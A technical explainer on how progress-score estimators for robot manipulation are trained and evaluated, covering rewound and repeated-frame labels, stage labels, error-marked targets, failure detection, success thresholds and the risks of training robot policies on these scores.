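ReTVL's scores dip at a mistake because people marked where each correction began. Researchers can also produce falling labels without marking, by editing videos of successful demonstrations.

### Playing a demonstration backward

ReWiND's training data include demonstrations that run forward for a while and then rewind. For a demonstration of T frames, the edit works as follows:

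- Pick a random frame i and discard everything after it.
- Pick a random number k and append the k frames before i in reverse order: i − 1, i − 2, and so on to i − k.
- Keep the usual labels t/T up to frame i, then label the appended frames (i − 1)/T, (i − 2)/T, and so on to (i − k)/T.

With i = 60 and k = 20, a clean 100-frame cup recording plays forward to frame 60 and then back to frame 40, so the label rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. If the rewind starts just after the gripper picks up the cup, the video looks roughly like a robot grasping the cup and then losing it.

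Every frame keeps its original label. Frame 40 is labeled 0.40 both when the video plays forward and when it rewinds, but its second appearance is at position 80 of the edited video, where a frame counter would predict 0.80. Rewinding therefore penalizes an estimator for relying on elapsed time. It helps little if the estimator receives one frame at a time, since each image still has the same label.

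Zhang and colleagues also trained ReWiND without rewinding and repeated the two tests they had used for position codes, on 17 simulated tasks absent from the training data. The correlation on the rollout-ranking test fell from 0.82 to 0.56, and the average gap between the scores of neighboring groups shrank from 0.41 to 0.27. On successful demonstrations of the unseen tasks, the correlation between score and time fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Rewinding, unlike the position codes, therefore helped on both tests. But the ranking test compares whole runs, so it doesn't show that the score falls at the right moment within a run.

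The SARM estimator also trains on rewound videos, and Chen and colleagues tested it with and without them on 36 real-robot shirt-folding rollouts: 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. A run counted as a predicted success if its final score was above 0.8 and its average over the last third was above 0.6. Among the remaining runs, the average score over the whole run separated partial successes from failures. SARM classified 35 of the 36 rollouts correctly when trained with rewound videos. Without them, it classified 30 correctly, and all six errors were on unsuccessful runs.

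On a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM classified 30 of 36 rollouts correctly with rewinding and 27 without it. Without rewinding, it classified all 12 successes correctly but only 15 of the 24 other runs. With rewinding, it got 10 of the successes and 20 of the other runs right. Rewinding seems to make the estimator less optimistic, which mostly helps but can make it miss a few real successes. The samples are small, but rewinding helped on both tasks and in the ReWiND experiment. Testing only on ordinary demonstrations would not have revealed the benefit, since the average squared error on shirt-folding demonstrations was 0.009 with rewinding and 0.008 without.

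### Repeating frames to create a stall

Rewinding provides rising and falling labels but no level ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, also create level labels. As Liang and colleagues describe the method, it takes chunks of a demonstration with t/T labels and keeps, repeats or reverses their frames. For the chunk from frame 41 to frame 50 of the cup recording, the labels could be:

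| Edit | What the model receives | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Frames 41 to 50 | Rises from 0.41 to 0.50 |
| Repeat | Frame 41, ten times | Stays at 0.41 |
| Reverse | Frames 50 to 41 | Falls from 0.50 to 0.41 |

The estimator builds on a world model, a model pretrained to predict how a scene will change. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that vision-language models are a weaker starting point because they learn mainly from still images or widely spaced video frames. The paper also introduces Suboptimal-Value-Bench, a set of 800 imperfect trajectories that include hesitations and retries, with human labels for individual frames. The World Value Model scored highest on this benchmark and on VOC for expert demonstrations. These results compare complete models with different pretraining, so they don't isolate the effect of the edited labels.

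A stall made by repeating a frame is also unusually easy to detect. A model that learns to recognize a frozen picture can still miss a stall in which the arm keeps moving, and VLAC's rule for static scenes has the same limitation.

### What edited demonstrations can't contain

Editing adds no new scenes, so it can't cover the earlier case in which a dropped cup ends up somewhere no demonstration shows.

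Reversing a demonstration can also produce the wrong motion. When a lift plays backward, the gripper lowers the cup to the table and lets go. In a real drop, the cup falls by itself while the griper stays where it was or continues toward the shelf. A reversed video of pouring water shows something physically impossible, and Liang and colleagues make the same point about reversed videos of falling objects. Wang and colleagues add that reversal doesn't necessarily reproduce how real mistakes unfold or how a robot recovers from them.

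Zhang and colleagues accept that some rewound sequences are physically implausible. They argue that a robot will never produce these sequences, so the estimator's scores for them shouldn't affect training. That is a fair point about the scores, but it doesn't tell us what the model learned from the sequences. If it learned to lower its score when the arm retraces its path, it could still miss a cup slipping out of the gripper while the arm moves forward.

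Reversal backfires when the demonstration contains a mistake. In the version of the cup recording where the cup slips, it leaves the gripper at frame 60 and is on the table by frame 62. Played backward from frame 65 to frame 55, the video shows the cup rising from the table into the gripper while the label falls from 0.65 to 0.55. The model learns to lower its score as the cup returns to the gripper. Correcting the time labels first, as UR-VC does, should reduce this problem.

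Tests of RynnValue give some evidence on how reversed frames affect the detection of real setbacks. Its training sequences include steps backward, with a rewind probability of 0.3 in those that mostly run forward. In the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter RynnValue model caught 50.7% of the falls in task state, nearly twice Robometer's share, but only 15.3% of the falls it predicted were real. The task state fell in a tenth of the scored steps, so RynnValue must have predicted a fall in about a third of them. Random guesses at that rate would have caught about a third of the falls, so RynnValue does better than chance, but it also lowers its score far too often. Liang and colleagues didn't test ReWiND, SARM or the World Value Model, which might do better.

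### Stage labels

Stage labels take more human work than edited videos because a person has to watch each recording. For SARM, Chen and colleagues divided shirt folding into steps such as grabbing, flattening and folding, and annotators marked the first and last frame of each step. The researchers discarded episodes that were missing a step or contained a serious mistake, such as an arm hitting the table hard.

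They then computed how much of an episode each stage takes up on average. If stage k lasts L_{i,k} frames in episode i, which has T_i frames in total, its share over M episodes is

ᾱ_k = (1/M) Σ_i L_{i,k}/T_i.

A frame t in stage k, which runs from frame s_k to frame e_k, gets the label

y_t = P_{k−1} + ᾱ_k (t − s_k)/(e_k − s_k),

where P_{k−1} is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages.

Suppose the dataset has two demonstrations with the same timings as in the earlier shirt example. The quick one has 30 seconds of flattening and 30 seconds of folding, and the slow one has 70 seconds of flattening and 30 seconds of folding. This time the slow one contains no mistake, and flattening takes longer only because the shirt starts more crumpled. Flattening takes up 0.50 of the quick demonstration and 0.70 of the slow one, so its average share is 0.60, and folding's is 0.40.

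| Moment | Time label, quick | Time label, slow | Stage-based label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through flattening (15 s, 35 s) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Shirt flattened (30 s, 70 s) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Halfway through folding (45 s, 85 s) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Shirt folded (60 s, 100 s) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The flattened shirt now has the same label, 0.60, in both demonstrations, which is the average of its two time labels. The label at every stage boundary is also the average of the time labels there, because adding up the average shares gives the average fraction of time elapsed. SARM therefore averages time labels over matching moments, as UR-VC does, but relies on people to identify those moments. It also shares UR-VC's weakness of giving a slow stage a large part of the scale even if the stage achieves little.

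Within a stage, the label still rises with time. If the operator in the slow demonstration pauses for ten seconds while flattening, the label rises by 0.60 × 10/70, or about 0.09. It rises by the same amount if the operator spends those ten seconds accidentally wrinkling the shirt. Stage labels correct for differences in speed, but they provide no examples of falling progress.

SARM's score can fall because the model trains on rewound videos, and also because it uses two networks in sequence. A stage network takes a sequence of images and the robot's joint positions and picks the most likely stage. A second network takes the same input plus that stage and estimates the fraction of the stage that is complete. If a half-folded shirt comes unfolded and the stage network returns to "flattening", the score drops to 0.60 or below, however much time has passed. The same design can turn a small misjudgment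 into a large error. A half-flattened shirt should score 0.30, but if the stage network mistakes it for one being folded, the score is at least 0.60.

### How SARM performed

Chen and colleagues compared SARM with a ReWiND estimator of matched size, trained on the same recordings. Of the 36 shirt-folding rollouts, SARM classified 35 correctly and ReWiND 27. Both recognized all 12 successes, so they differed only on the 24 runs that did not fully succeed. The gap was much smaller on the dish task, where SARM classified 30 correctly and ReWiND 28. That task is shorter and doesn't involve deformable objects, so elapsed time may be a better guide to progress.

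The amount of annotated data seems to have mattered more than how finely people divided the task. SARM used 500 episodes annotated with coarse stages and 200 others annotated with fine ones, and held back a tenth of each set for testing. A version trained only on the coarse set classified 32 of the 36 shirt-folding rollouts correctly, while a version trained only on the fine set classified 20 correctly. The coarse set also covered a wider range of situations, so the number of episodes may not fully explain the difference.

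The researchers then used increases in the score to weight 200 hours of shirt-folding demonstrations for imitation learning, much as in the ReTVL experiments. The table shows the number of successes in 12 attempts after 40,000 training steps.

| Training method | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 1 (8%) | 0 (0%) |
| Only demonstrations of up to two minutes | 7 (58%) | 0 (0%) |
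| ReWiND weights | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) |
| SARM weights | 10 (83%) | 8 (67%) |

Across both starting points, the policy with SARM weights succeeded in 18 of 24 attempts and the one with ReWiND weights in 9. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time, assuming independent attempts. However, each method had only one policy, and SARM differs from ReWiND in its architecture as well as its labels, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

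Keeping only short demonstrations worked about as well as ReWiND's weights when the shirt started flat. This fits the earlier observation that differences in raw time labels mostly reflect the length of the demonstration. But the length filter failed completely on crumpled shirts, perhaps because short demonstrations give the policy few examples of difficult flattening.

### Marking the errors themselves

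SARM leaves out episodes with serious mistakes, although an estimator could learn from them what a setback looks like. Wang and colleagues keep such mistakes in ReSTEP, their dataset of 3,156 annotated episodes. A robot handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles, and the marked errors include empty grasps and drops.

Mistakes occur in 263 episodes, all but 18 of them in the bottle task. Most of the bottle mistakes come from runs in which a policy worked by itself and a person stepped in when necessary. The bottle data contain 400 marked errors, averaging 55 frames (1.8 seconds) each. Every episode in ReSTEP ends in success, so an estimator trained on it learns only from setbacks that the robot recovered from.

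Outside errors, the targets work much like SARM's, with each stage covering a fixed part of the scale. Suppose an error lasts L frames, the target was v just before it, and the target had been rising by α per frame. During the error, the target falls by β per frame:

β = min(α, v/L).

The target therefore falls as fast as it had been rising, unless that would take it below zero. After the error, it rises at a new rate that brings it to the normal value at the end of the stage. If the error ends at frame c, the stage ends at frame d, and the stage's final value is B, the new rate is

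α⁺ = (B − (v − βL))/(d − c).

Take a stage that runs from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames, with an error from frame 40 to frame 60.

- The target first rises by 0.25/100 = 0.0025 per frame, so it reaches 0.25 + 40 × 0.0025 = 0.35 when the error begins.
- The limit v/L is 0.35/20 = 0.0175, which is higher than 0.0025, so the target falls by 0.0025 per frame and reaches 0.30 at frame 60.
- The remaining 40 frames have to cover the 0.20 between 0.30 and 0.50, so the target rises by 0.005 per frame.

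A raw time label would have kept rising during the error, so the new target gets the direction right. But the size of the fall is a convention. It depends on how long the error lasts and how fast the target was rising, not on how much work the robot lost. If a bottle slips out of the gripper in 10 frames, the target falls by only 0.025, even if the robot has to start the stage again. If the robot spends 60 frames closing its gripper on air, the target falls by 0.15, even though a missed grasp undoes no work. The doubled rate after the error is also a convention, since the robot doesn't necessarily work faster after a mistake. Wang and colleagues call the targets an annotation-based proxy.

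The frame comparisons in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* avoid setting a depth, and Event2Reward also learns from comparisons around annotated events.

### What REMORA adds to the marked errors

Wang and colleagues train an estimator called REMORA on these targets. It keeps a compact visual memory that it updates with every frame, and predicts a probability for each of 201 progress values. Averaging a distribution with two peaks can produce a score that matches neither, as the belly-up doll example showed, so REMORA instead picks the peak closest to its previous score. If its last score was 0.30 and the new distribution has peaks at 0.25 and 0.70, it outputs 0.25.

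On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes, using the nearest peak as the score instead of the distribution's median reduced the average error from 0.060 to 0.033. On the parcel task, where only one of 196 test episodes contained a mistake, the two methods performed about equally. Choosing the nearest peak could also delay the response to a sudden loss of progress. If true progress suddenly falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and the distribution still has a peak at 0.55, the score stays near 0.55 until that peak disappears.

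Wang and colleagues trained SARM on the same targets for comparison.

| Measure | Parcels, REMORA | Parcels, SARM | Bottles, REMORA | Bottles, SARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| Rank correlation with the targets | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.959 | 0.978 |

REMORA's scores were also smoother, with about a third as much frame-to-frame change in slope. But on the bottle task, its advantage in average error was tiny, and SARM had the higher rank correlation. The parcel results provide almost no evidence about setbacks because the test set has only one.

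The experiment compares estimators that all learned from targets that fall during errors, so the results don't establish how much the error marks helped. Measuring that would require training REMORA on the stages alone and checking whether its score still falls during marked errors.

### Negative targets for failed runs

ReSTEP has no failed runs, and SARM's annotated data exclude episodes that lack a required stage. *Motus2* does use failures, and it needs only one outcome label per run instead of marks on individual errors. For a segment of a failed run that starts at frame t and lasts Δt frames, *Motus2* reverses the sign of the relative target described earlier:

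−Δt/(T − t).

It gives the same negative targets to recordings of robots doing something unrelated to the instruction. Negative targets are reasonable throughout those recordings, but they can be wrong for most of a failed attempt at the right task.

Suppose a robot grasps the cup correctly between frames 20 and 30 of a 100-frame run and drops it between frames 80 and 90. The label for the grasp is −10/80 = −0.125. In a successful run of the same length, the label for an identical grasp would be +0.125. If both cases are equally common and the model can't tell which run will fail, its average prediction for a correct grasp will be zero.

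The size of the penalty also depends on when the frames occur, not on the mistake. The drop gets a target of −10/20 = −0.50, while the last ten frames get −10/10 = −1.00, even if the arm only hangs above the table. If the robot had dropped the cup between frames 40 and 50, the target for the drop would have been just −0.17. Negative targets therefore mark the run as bad without identifying the part that made it bad.

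*Motus2* limits the damage by never training its policy to imitate actions from failed runs. Those runs train only the parts of the model that predict what an action will do and score the predicted result. On two real tasks with 20 attempts each, the starting policy succeeded 26 times out of 40. Letting the robot choose the highest-scoring of several candidate actions gave 27 successes, training the policy on the scores gave 29, and doing both gave 30. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the comparison doesn't include an evaluator trained without negative targets.

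Failed runs can be split up instead. VLAC-Cut, another estimator in the survey by Liang and colleagues, judges the direction of each change, diagnoses its cause, and cuts a run into segments to keep or discard. A good grasp can then remain in the training data even if the robot later drops the cup. VLAC-Cut had the highest F1 for falls on the survey's benchmark among specialized evaluators given a single camera view, but its F1 was only 0.272 and it missed almost three-quarters of the falls.

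## Why can a high progress score not show that the task was completed?

An estimator could register every slip and recovery correctly and still not show whether the robot finished the task. Suppose a robot has to push a plug into a wall socket. Suppose also that in a typical 100-frame demonstration, the plug touches the rim of the socket around frame 96 and is fully inserted for the last few frames, whose labels average about 0.98. A well-fitted estimator would then score a plug resting on the rim at about 0.96 and a fully inserted plug at about 0.98. If the robot stops with the plug on the rim, the run has failed, but 0.96 is still a correct estimate of what the labels measure, because about 96% of the demonstration's time had passed when the plug reached the rim.

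### What successful demonstrations leave out

The last frame of each demonstration is labeled 1 because engineers chose only recordings of runs already known to have succeeded. Every episode therefore has the same outcome, so the data can't show how a successful run differs from a failed one.

Every plug demonstration ends with the plug in the socket and the gripper open after releasing it. Either fact predicts a label near 1, so a network can fit the labels well by detecting the open gripper and ignoring the plug. Learning which of the two indicates completion would require a run in which the gripper opened but left the plug on the rim, and a training set of successes contains no such run.

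Training also barely penalizes the network for failing to distinguish small differences in the plug's position. If it gives a plug at the rim and a seated plug the same score, 0.97, each frame adds only 0.01² = 0.0001 to the squared error. Giving frames 20 and 60 the same score, 0.40, would add 0.04 per frame, 400 times as much.

Even if the estimator separates the two states by 0.02, a little noise is enough to mix them up. If scores average 0.98 for seated plugs and 0.96 for plugs on the rim, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.97 accepts 69% of the seated plugs and 31% of those on the rim. The demonstrations can't be used to measure that 31% error rate because none of them ends with the plug on the rim.

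Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Let x be what the camera shows at the end of a run, and p the share of runs in which the policy succeeds. Then

P(success | x) = p·P(x | success) / [p·P(x | success) + (1 − p)·P(x | failure)].

Successful demonstrations provide information only about P(x | success), the probability that a successful run ends with a view like x. Suppose this probability is 90% and the policy succeeds half the time. If 1% of failed runs also end with a view like x, a run that ends this way has a 0.45/(0.45 + 0.005) ≈ 99% chance of being a success. If 60% of failed runs end this way, the chance is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. The estimator gives x the same progress score in both cases because it is trained on the same demonstrations.

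One response is to give less reward to behavior that doesn't resemble a success. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, point out that progress-based rewards may stay high after an incorrect transition. Their model learns from successful demonstrations how the scene should change next, and the reward depends on how closely the actual change matches that prediction in direction and size. This should lower the reward when a plug falls to the floor. It's less clear that it would do so when the plug stops two millimeters short, since nearly all of the movement matches. It could also penalize a harmless detour, because demonstrations alone don't determine which departures matter.

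### Why a separate success output can have the same problem

Some estimators have a success head, a small extra output that gives the probability that the task is complete. But if this head is trained only on successful demonstrations, its positive examples are final frames and its negative examples are earlier frames of the same runs. It learns to tell the end of a successful run from the middle of one, which is different from telling a successful ending from a failed one.

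Robometer's success head has a target of 0 before the task is complete and 1 afterward. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues exclude from its training frames whose progress label is close to but not equal to 1, because these frames are often visually ambiguous. This is reasonable, since the exact moment of completion is uncertain. But the excluded frames include those where the plug is touching the rim, so the head gets little training on the images that most resemble near misses.

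It's also easy to use the wrong output. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library from Hugging Face, includes the model by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues and by default returns the progress score of the last frame. A user who wants to know whether the task was completed has to select the success output instead, which is 1 if the predicted probability of success is above a set threshold and 0 otherwise.

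### When a threshold may be good enough

Successful demonstrations alone don't determine how an estimator will judge whether a task was completed, but an estimator may still judge correctly. A pretrained model may already have learned from other data what an open drawer or an empty plate looks like. If the goal state is familiar and looks very different from the usual failures, a threshold on the progress score may work well. This is probably part of why simple thresholds on SARM's scores worked so well for shirt folding, since a neatly folded shirt looks very different from a crumpled one.

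Thresholds are much less promising when success leaves little visible trace. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot has to hit the enter key on a keyboard. The only evidence of success is a change on the screen that isn't visible in the final frame. In the failed run, the gripper comes close to the correct key without pressing it. Robometer gave this run nearly the same score as the successful one, and RoboReward scored it as a success. The paper's own method separated the two runs, although the example was chosen to illustrate that method.

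### How Robometer learns from failed runs

Robometer's solution is to train on failures without deciding how much progress each one made. It has three outputs, which share one vision-language model, and training minimizes the sum of their losses:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference.

The first two use the time-based targets described above. For the third, the model receives two videos and one instruction and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the better video, so it is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and 1.61 when it is 0.2.

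The pairs come from three sources:

- **Different outcomes.** Both videos have the same instruction, but one is a successful demonstration and the other a failed or less complete run.
- **Different instructions.** One video matches the instruction and the other shows a different task. Every frame of the mismatched video also has a progress target of 0.
- **Rewound video.** A forward clip is better than a version of it that runs partly or wholly backward.

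Failed runs usually have no progress labels, since nobody has recorded how far each attempt got or when it went wrong, but they still contribute through the comparisons. The arm moves in much the same way in a good demonstration as in a run that leaves the plug on the rim. When the two are paired, the network has to use the plug's position to predict which run is better, and successful demonstrations alone don't provide this information.

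The full training set has about 1.06 million trajectories, of which roughly 140,000 come from sources that mix successful and failed runs. Nearly three-quarters of those 140,000 are simulated. Liang and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of their paper that the model may miss rare or subtle failures that its training data don't cover.

Comparing two runs also shows only which is better. A model can correctly rank one failed run above another without detecting that neither finished the task.

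### What preferences and failures added

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained one version of Robometer on progress alone, one with preferences but no failed runs, and one with both preferences and failed runs. They tested all three on new scenes from six robot setups. In a smaller experiment in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, they trained on 1,709 successful demonstrations and tested on tasks from LIBERO-90, a part of the benchmark that the training data didn't include. They added 1,929 failed runs for the third version.

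In the table, ranking agreement is Kendall's τ between the final scores and the true order of failed, suboptimal and successful runs. The gap is the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed runs.

| Test | Training | VOC | Ranking agreement | Success–failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes | Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| New scenes | With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
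| New scenes | With preferences and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| LIBERO-90 | Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| LIBERO-90 | With preferences | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| LIBERO-90 | With preferences and failed runs | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

On the new scenes, VOC hardly changed, while the gap between successes and failures quadrupled. Excluding ties, the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 66% to 82%. Judged by VOC alone, the three versions would have seemed equally good.

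In the paper's breakdown by robot, however, the progress-only version's VOC averaged 0.81 over the six setups, because it was only 0.20 on one of them. On the other five, its VOC was at least 0.89, and its average ranking agreement and gap were close to those in the table.

On the new scenes, preferences raised ranking agreement by 0.23 before the training data included failed runs, and adding failed runs raised it by another 0.10. This is compatible with the argument about success-only data, since a rewound video or a mismatched instruction provides a crude example of an unfinished task. Failed runs mattered more in LIBERO-90, but the researchers produced the failures for both training and testing by adding random noise to the actions in successful demonstrations. The two sets of failures were therefore unusually alike, and real failures may be harder to learn from.

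Wrong tasks are also easier to recognize than poor attempts at the right task. When Robometer compared two videos, it chose the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. When both videos showed the right task, it chose the better attempt 82.5% of the time.

Having failures in the training data doesn't guarantee a large gap. In a separate experiment, the researchers adapted models to RoboFAC, a dataset with 9,440 failed and 1,282 successful runs. Robometer's base model, without Robometer's reward training, reached a VOC of 0.727 after full fine-tuning but a gap of only 0.008. Before any adaptation, Robometer had a lower VOC, 0.652, but a gap of 0.141, which rose to 0.302 after full fine-tuning. The base model's small gap might be due to the short training, but it is another case in which a higher VOC didn't come with a better ability to recognize success.

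### How well Robometer detects failures

An average gap of 0.32 doesn't show how often a verdict on a single run would be correct, because the scores of successes and failures can overlap. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested such verdicts on 30 successful and 70 failed runs of seven tasks, in scenes new to the model. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and the other half were runs that stalled or stopped too soon.

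The procedure computed the correlation between the progress score and time over a short sliding window, and flagged a failure if the correlation fell below −0.5. But if the success head gave a probability of at least 0.5, the run counted as a success anyway. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Detector | Failures correctly flagged | Successes correctly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 95% | 10% |
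| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 100% |
| RoboReward-4B | 69% | 63% |
| Robometer | 77% | 70% |

Robometer had the best balance, but it still missed almost a quarter of the failures and rejected three in ten successes. It flagged every failure when moving a banana but only 54% when folding a towel, where it also rejected 44% of the successes. Its overall acceptance rate for successful runs is imprecise because there were only 30 of them. If it accepted 21, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 83%.

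Robometer's reported average F1 is 0.81. Because 70% of the runs were failures, a detector that called every run a failure would score slightly higher, at about 0.82.

### Grading how each episode ended

The most direct remedy is to have people label whether each run succeeded, so that a model can learn from both successful and failed endings, as the value function of Amin and colleagues does. But the failures have to include near misses, because even thousands of runs in which the robot never reaches the socket won't teach a model to recognize a plug resting on its rim.

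*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) grades the state at the end of an episode from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, a 4 means only one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means every requirement is met. The grade does not depend on how long the robot took to reach the final state.

Most of their source videos are successful demonstrations, so they create lower-graded examples by pairing a video with a different instruction or by keeping the instruction and cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 for its original instruction, a partial grade for "place pepper in the shelf", and a 1 for an instruction to clean the pot. Language models write the new instructions and check the proposed grades, and people verify the test set. The training data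 also include 7,337 graded attempts by real policies from the RoboArena project.

In an ablation with the 4-billion-parameter model, the average error on the whole benchmark was 0.845 grades with all the training data, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without either kind of artificial negative. The improvement is large, but many of the test examples were made by the same two methods. On the RoboArena part, which has real policy failures, the error was 0.806 with the artificial negatives and 0.797 without them. The artificial negatives seem to train the model to use the instruction in many different scenes, but the ablation gives no evidence that they improve its judgment of real failures on the one robot platform that RoboArena covers.

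Changing the instruction also doesn't produce new physical endings. The plug is still fully seated in every complete video, and a shortened video usually ends with the gripper still holding it, so neither shows a plug released on the rim. RoboReward had trouble with real near misses of this kind. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used its 4-billion-parameter model to train a robot to put corn in a pot, the robot tended to drop the corn nearby, and the model often gave those attempts a 5.

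The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.665 grades, the lowest of 22 models when Lee and colleagues published their benchmark in January 2026. Its scores are useful for telling poor runs from good ones. But a near miss and a success differ by only one grade, so a model with this average error could often mistake one for the other.

### Writing down what success means

General-purpose models can also judge the final state without robot-specific training, but their judgments tend to be biased toward success. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the video for the task "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that rewarded pixel changes between frames, which measure movement rather than progress in either task.

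The D&A method works in two steps. A vision-language model first describes what happened in the video. It receives a list of objects but not the instruction, so it can't just describe the intended result. The model then writes an explicit criterion for success and scores the description against it. In an ablation on Robometer's new-scenes test, direct prompting had a ranking agreement of 0.486. Adding the criterion raised it to 0.561, and the complete method reached 0.626.

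With stronger models, D&A has overtaken Robometer on this test, reaching a ranking agreement of 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.734 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with Robometer's 0.64. These results suggest that knowing what counts as success can partly make up for a lack of robot failures in training. But the method depends on a verbal description, and according to the paper, precise spatial relationships and distances are difficult to put into words. A plug two millimeters out of its socket is one such case. Ranking agreement also doesn't measure how often a fixed threshold would correctly classify an attempt as a success or failure.

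### Separate detectors and better sensors

For a single task, a much simpler detector may be enough. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) studied simulated episodes that a robot's own check had marked as successful. In a peg-insertion task, 159 of 500 such episodes had actually failed. Bedi trained one detector on the robot's joint speeds and another on the final camera image, using the simulator's true outcomes as labels.

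On 150 test episodes, the joint-speed detector caught 65% of the false successes, and the image detector caught 94% (45 of 48). The image detector wrongly rejected one of the 102 real successes. It used three numbers: the peg's horizontal and vertical position in the image and the area it covered. With labeled failures and a clear view, telling real successes from false ones does not always require a large model.

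The study is small, with one scripted controller, one random seed and a simulator without sensor noise. A real camera may not have such a clear view of the peg. The joint-speed result is probably even more optimistic, because Bedi found that it relied on tiny differences that real sensors would miss. Adding force data did not measurably improve the results.

A sensor helps most when it measures whether the goal was reached, not just how the robot moved. To check that a plug is connected, engineers could test whether current flows or whether the plug stays in place when the robot pulls it gently. Robometer does not receive contact forces or exact object positions, so it can miss a loose connection until the plug visibly moves.

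### Setting a threshold on real outcomes

Any of these scores still needs a threshold if the system has to accept or reject a run. To set one, engineers can collect runs from the policy they intend to use, have people or a reliable sensor label the outcomes, and measure how many successes and failures would pass at each threshold. They should then check the chosen threshold on runs they didn't use to select it. There is no single correct value even for one model. In the Robometer work, the success head's threshold was 0.5 for detecting failures but 0.6 for ending episodes during robot training.

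The share of accepted runs that are successes also depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. If the policy succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs, the threshold accepts 90 successes and 180 failures, so only 33% of the accepted runs are successes. If the policy succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs, the threshold accepts 720 successes and 40 failures, so 95% of the accepted runs are successes.

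The results are similar for Robometer, which accepted an average of 70% of successes and 23% of failures in the failure-detection test. If those rates held for both policies, an accepted run would be a real success about 25% of the time for the weaker policy and 92% for the stronger one.

False positives were a serious problem in one of the real-robot experiments by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues. The robot had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table, and the starting policy succeeded 20% of the time. During training, RoboReward correctly labeled 6 attempts as successes but also produced 45 false positives, often when the robot had moved the wrong object, so only 12% of its positive labels were right. Robometer correctly labeled 18 successes and had no false positives. The two models guided separate training runs and so evaluated different attempts, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

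A policy that rarely succeeds needs a very strict threshold. If the policy succeeds in only 10% of runs and the threshold accepts 90% of those successes, it can accept at most 1.1% of failed runs for 90% of accepted runs to be real successes. To show with 95% confidence that the false acceptance rate is this low, engineers would need to test about 270 failed runs and have none accepted.

As a policy improves, it succeeds more often, but its remaining failures may be harder to recognize. An early policy might miss the socket completely, while a later one might leave the plug on the rim. If the later policy succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs and 720 of those successes are accepted, a rise in the false-acceptance rate from 20% to 60% would reduce the share of accepted runs that are real successes from 95% to 86%. Engineers who set a threshold using early failures therefore need to recheck it on new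 runs after the policy improves.

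## What happens when a robot is trained on these scores?

Training shifts a policy toward behavior that gets more reward, including behavior that gets it only because the estimator is wrong. How much harm a wrong score does depends on how the score is used in training. Engineers can use the score itself as the reward, use changes in the score as the reward, or use the scores to decide which recorded actions the robot should imitate most.

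### Paying the score at every step

Suppose a robot receives its progress score as a reward at every step, and the episode ends when the task is done. A robot that holds the plug just short of the socket for 100 steps, at a score of 0.9, receives a total reward of 90. A robot that finishes in 10 steps receives at most 10. The robot that waits receives at least nine times as much, even if the estimator is right at every step. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the totals are about 57 for waiting and at most 9.6 for finishing.

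Several changes can remove this incentive. If the episode continues after completion and the score stays at 1.0, a robot that finishes early can earn close to 100 over the same 100 steps. ReWiND adds a success bonus, which would have to exceed 80 in this example. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Robometer's published recipe, which subtracts 1 from the score at every step until the model's success output ends the episode. Waiting 100 steps at 0.9 then gives a total of −10, while finishing after 10 steps at 0.9 gives about −1.

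A time-trained score can work as the only reward, at least in simulation. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains an estimator on three frames at a time from a successful video: a starting frame i, a current frame j and a goal frame g. The target is (j − i)/(g − i). If the start is frame 20 and the goal is frame 60, frame 50 gets 30/40 = 0.75. The model predicts a mean and a spread, and the robot's reward is the mean minus a penalty for uncertainty.

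Early in training, a robot's clumsy movements produce scenes that no demonstration contains, and the estimator can score these scenes far too high. Ayalew and colleagues therefore keep training the estimator while the robot learns. For frames from the robot's recent attempts, the target is 0.9 times the current prediction. A scene with a score of 0.60 gets the target 0.54, and once the model has learned that, the target drops to 0.49. Expert frames keep their time labels, which keep the scores of scenes that resemble demonstrations from falling too.

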